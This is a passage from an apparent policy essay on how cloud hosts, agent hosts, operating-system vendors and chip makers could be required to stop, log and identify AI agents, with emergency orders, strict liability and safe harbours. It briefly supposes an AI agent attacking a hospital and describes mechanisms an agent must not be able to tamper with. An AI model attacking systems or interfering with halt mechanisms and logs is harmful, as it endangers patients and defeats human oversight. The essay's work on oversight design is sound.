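Not everything Smith suggested would help Microsoft. He told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 the most powerful computing should perhaps be "in a national lab rather than at a company like Microsoft". The proposal could also be sound even if Microsoft would profit from it, provided small cloud providers could afford to comply. KBY Technologies cites reports that President Trump would probably veto such a bill, so it may not get far for now.

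### Emergency orders and strict liability

Perez would separate the ability to stop a system from the authority to decide when to stop it. Whoever controls a point where an agent can be halted would have to maintain a way to halt it and use it when ordered. In an emergency, a public authority could issue time-limited orders to compute providers, gateways that pass requests to models, and websites that host models. A cloud company would have to be able to stop a customer's agent but would not have to judge whether the agent was dangerous. The public authority would need evidence to make that judgment, so Perez also wants regulators and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to it.

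Perez describes an accident that shows why the duty to use the switch matters. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and the steps caught his shirt. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Everyone there had the means and the authority to stop the escalator, but nobody was responsible for doing so. A cloud company with an excellent off switch but no duty to use it might also fail to act.

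Someone who forged an emergency order could shut down a hospital's servers, so Perez wants recipients to verify both who sent an order and whether the sender has the authority to require that particular measure. The agent must not be able to interfere with either check. The body issuing the order would also have to contact the right companies, tell them in what sequence to act and confirm that each stop had worked. The United States has no obvious body to do this. A June 2026 executive order divided AI security tasks among five officials without putting any of them in charge.

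Governments can misuse such a power or keep it for too long. A time limit helps because officials have to justify each renewal. The order against Claude Fable 5 had no published legal basis. A law on emergency orders should at least require one, along with prompt court review.

Another approach is to make infrastructure providers pay for harm after it happens. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite. American law holds people who do such exceptionally dangerous things liable for the harm they cause, however careful they were. Under such a rule, a hosting provider and a model's user might be "jointly and severally" liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from either. Courts would no longer need to decide what reasonable care means in a fast-changing field. Porcaro concedes that this kind of liability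 has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, so a data breach might not qualify.

Making hosts pay for harm suits some better than others. A company that runs the model can filter requests, so liability would encourage it to take better precautions. But a company that only rents out servers could do little to recognise the hospital attacker in advance. The attacker would probably have vanished or have no money, so the hosting company would pay for all the damage.

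### Objections and replies

Hosting companies that feared that bill would also treat honest customers differently. Suppose a host makes $5 a month from a small customer and would owe $1 million if the customer's agent caused serious harm. On average, it would lose money on any customer with more than a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing such harm each month. Since the host can't measure risks that small, it would probably raise its prices and refuse anyone who looked unusual, such as a security researcher or a customer from a country with many fraudsters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil-liberties group, has long opposed making infrastructure companies police online speech, partly because they can often take down a whole site but not a single page.

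A safe harbour would reduce this problem. The law could list the steps a host must take and protect any host that took them, as American copyright law does for internet companies that cut off repeat infringers. A host would then risk damages for ignoring a valid order but not for failing to predict a crime. The host should also be liable to customers it suspends carelessly, because otherwise suspending too many people would be the safer choice.

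Privacy is a good reason to keep these duties narrow. Identity checks on every rented server would end anonymous hosting, which some dissidents and journalists depend on. A high threshold protects nearly all of them, because publishing takes far less computing power than 18 H100s provide. Lowering it would affect more customers with ordinary reasons for secrecy, such as start-ups that don't want to reveal what they are building. Compulsory monitoring of what customers run would be much worse, because hosts would have to weaken the encrypted memory that lets a hospital analyse patients' records on rented machines.

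Small hosts worry about the cost of compliance. If it takes a team costing $2 million a year, a cloud provider with $100 billion in revenue spends 0.002% of it, while a host with $10 million spends 20%. The blog Interconnected called customer checks a classic case of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they regulate, and said it had no good solution. It still supported the checks, partly because start-ups that build AI products could leave the paperwork to their cloud provider. Shared tools would help, as would exempting hosts that don't rent out large groups of AI chips. But a rule that covers only big customers will tend to push them towards cloud providers that already have compliance departments.

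Criminals can also use cloud providers abroad. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that a country struggles to enforce its laws on infrastructure outside its territory and that other states may contest the attempt. Their survey suggests that users of the best chips once had few options abroad. Of the 187 cloud locations they counted in October 2023, only nine offered the H100, and eight of those were in the United States. Older AI chips were available in 30 countries. The survey did not count chips, and their availability has surely changed since then, so American rules probably have less reach today.

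Attackers can buy hardware if they have enough money, or hijack other people's, as intruders have done with open Ollama servers. Safety obligations on cloud providers will therefore stop some attackers but only delay others. Common international rules would close some of the gaps, and Microsoft proposes a shared minimum standard for identifying customers and their owners. That standard would cover the six largest cloud providers only if China joined.

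The last objection is that developers will take less care if they expect cloud providers to catch problems. In the hospital case this risk seems small, because the attacker has already removed the developer's safeguards. It is more serious before a release. Moonshot should not be able to justify publishing a dangerous model by saying that Amazon will check who runs it. Microsoft's plan to exempt open-weight models from testing and rely on customer checks is uncomfortably close to that argument. The law can limit the problem by making each company responsible for what it controls. The developer would be responsible for testing and releasing the model, and the host for stopping a machine when ordered. A host that had to compensate a victim could recover the money from whoever caused the harm.

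### Testing five duties separately

These objections apply with very different force to different duties. The table considers a company that rents out servers.

| Duty | Does the company hold the control? | Can it see when to act? | Who bears the cost of a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify customers | Yes, because it opens the accounts | Yes, if the trigger is the number of chips | Honest customers whom it delays or refuses |
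| Keep records | Yes | It needs no trigger | Customers, if someone steals or misuses the records |
| Offer safe default settings | Yes, for software it supplies | It needs no trigger | Customers, who spend time changing a setting |
| Maintain a tested way to stop a workload | Yes, for its own machines | Only with a complaint or an order | The customer, and everyone who uses the customer's service |
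| Monitor use | Only in part | Rarely | Mostly innocent customers |

Safe defaults should come first because they require little from providers. A host that offers OpenClaw as a package could block access from the public internet until the owner allows it, and could store the agent's log on a separate machine where the agent cannot delete it. These defaults would not stop an attacker, who would change the settings, but they could help owners who are careless or don't know better, probably the majority of the tens of thousands of people who left OpenClaw exposed.

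Identity checks make sense for large orders of AI chips. For a cheap server, a payment method and a contact who answers messages are enough, since a victim mostly needs to reach someone quickly. The host's records can be limited to which customer had which internet address and when. Investigators can then connect an attack to an account without anyone reading the customer's files. Investigators should need a court order to see these records, except in an emergency.

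The duty to maintain a way to stop a workload fills the largest gap in current law. It has to include testing, because an untested procedure may fail when it is needed. A regulator could ask a cloud company twice a year to freeze a dummy workload, copy its memory and disk, restart it and report how long each step took. The company would learn whether its staff could do this without disrupting other customers.

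Monitoring fails the test for rented servers. It passes more easily where the provider hosts the model, because a provider that receives every prompt can run a classifier on it. Amazon and Microsoft already do this for some of the models they sell. A law could require it for the most capable models without making providers inspect rented servers.

### Four kinds of company

The same duty can suit one infrastructure company and be useless for another.

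| Duty | Large cloud | Small agent host | Operating-system vendor | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify customers | Yes, for large orders | Contact and payment details | No | Only its direct buyers |
| Keep records | Yes | Yes, of who used which address | Few that would help | Sales records |
| Offer safe defaults | Yes | Yes | Yes, its most useful duty | Yes, in firmware |
| Maintain a tested stop | Yes | Yes, for one customer at a time | Only on locked devices | Not with current chips |
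| Monitor use | Only for models it hosts | Only for models it hosts | No | No |

A small agent host often rents its machines from a large cloud, which may know the host but none of its customers. If one customer's agent attacks a hospital and the host cannot isolate it, the cloud may have to choose between letting the attack continue and cutting off all the host's customers. Railway's eight-hour outage shows how much damage cutting everyone off can do. Small hosts therefore need a way to stop a single customer more than they need a compliance department. Many also have no staff on duty on weekend nights, so they might arrange for the cloud to freeze a particular machine for them.

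Operating-system vendors differ too much for a single rule. Apple can disable a feature on its locked phones through an update, but requiring it to stop programs on people's phones would be a drastic response to the small models that phones can run. Linux, which runs most cloud servers, has many contributors and distributors, and anyone can change a copy. Requiring them to maintain a way to stop programs would burden volunteers and companies like Red Hat, and a hostile owner could delete the code from their machine. Vendors can do more good by confining agents by default, so that a new agent starts with access to one folder instead of everything its user can open.

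A chip maker is even less involved in how its chips are used day to day. NVIDIA knows who bought a chip from it, but not necessarily who is renting that chip, and it cannot remotely stop an individual customer's program. The chip licences that might let it do so exist only as designs. A better duty for chip makers would be to supply working attestation and fix flaws in it promptly, so that developers and cloud providers can check for themselves what a machine is running.
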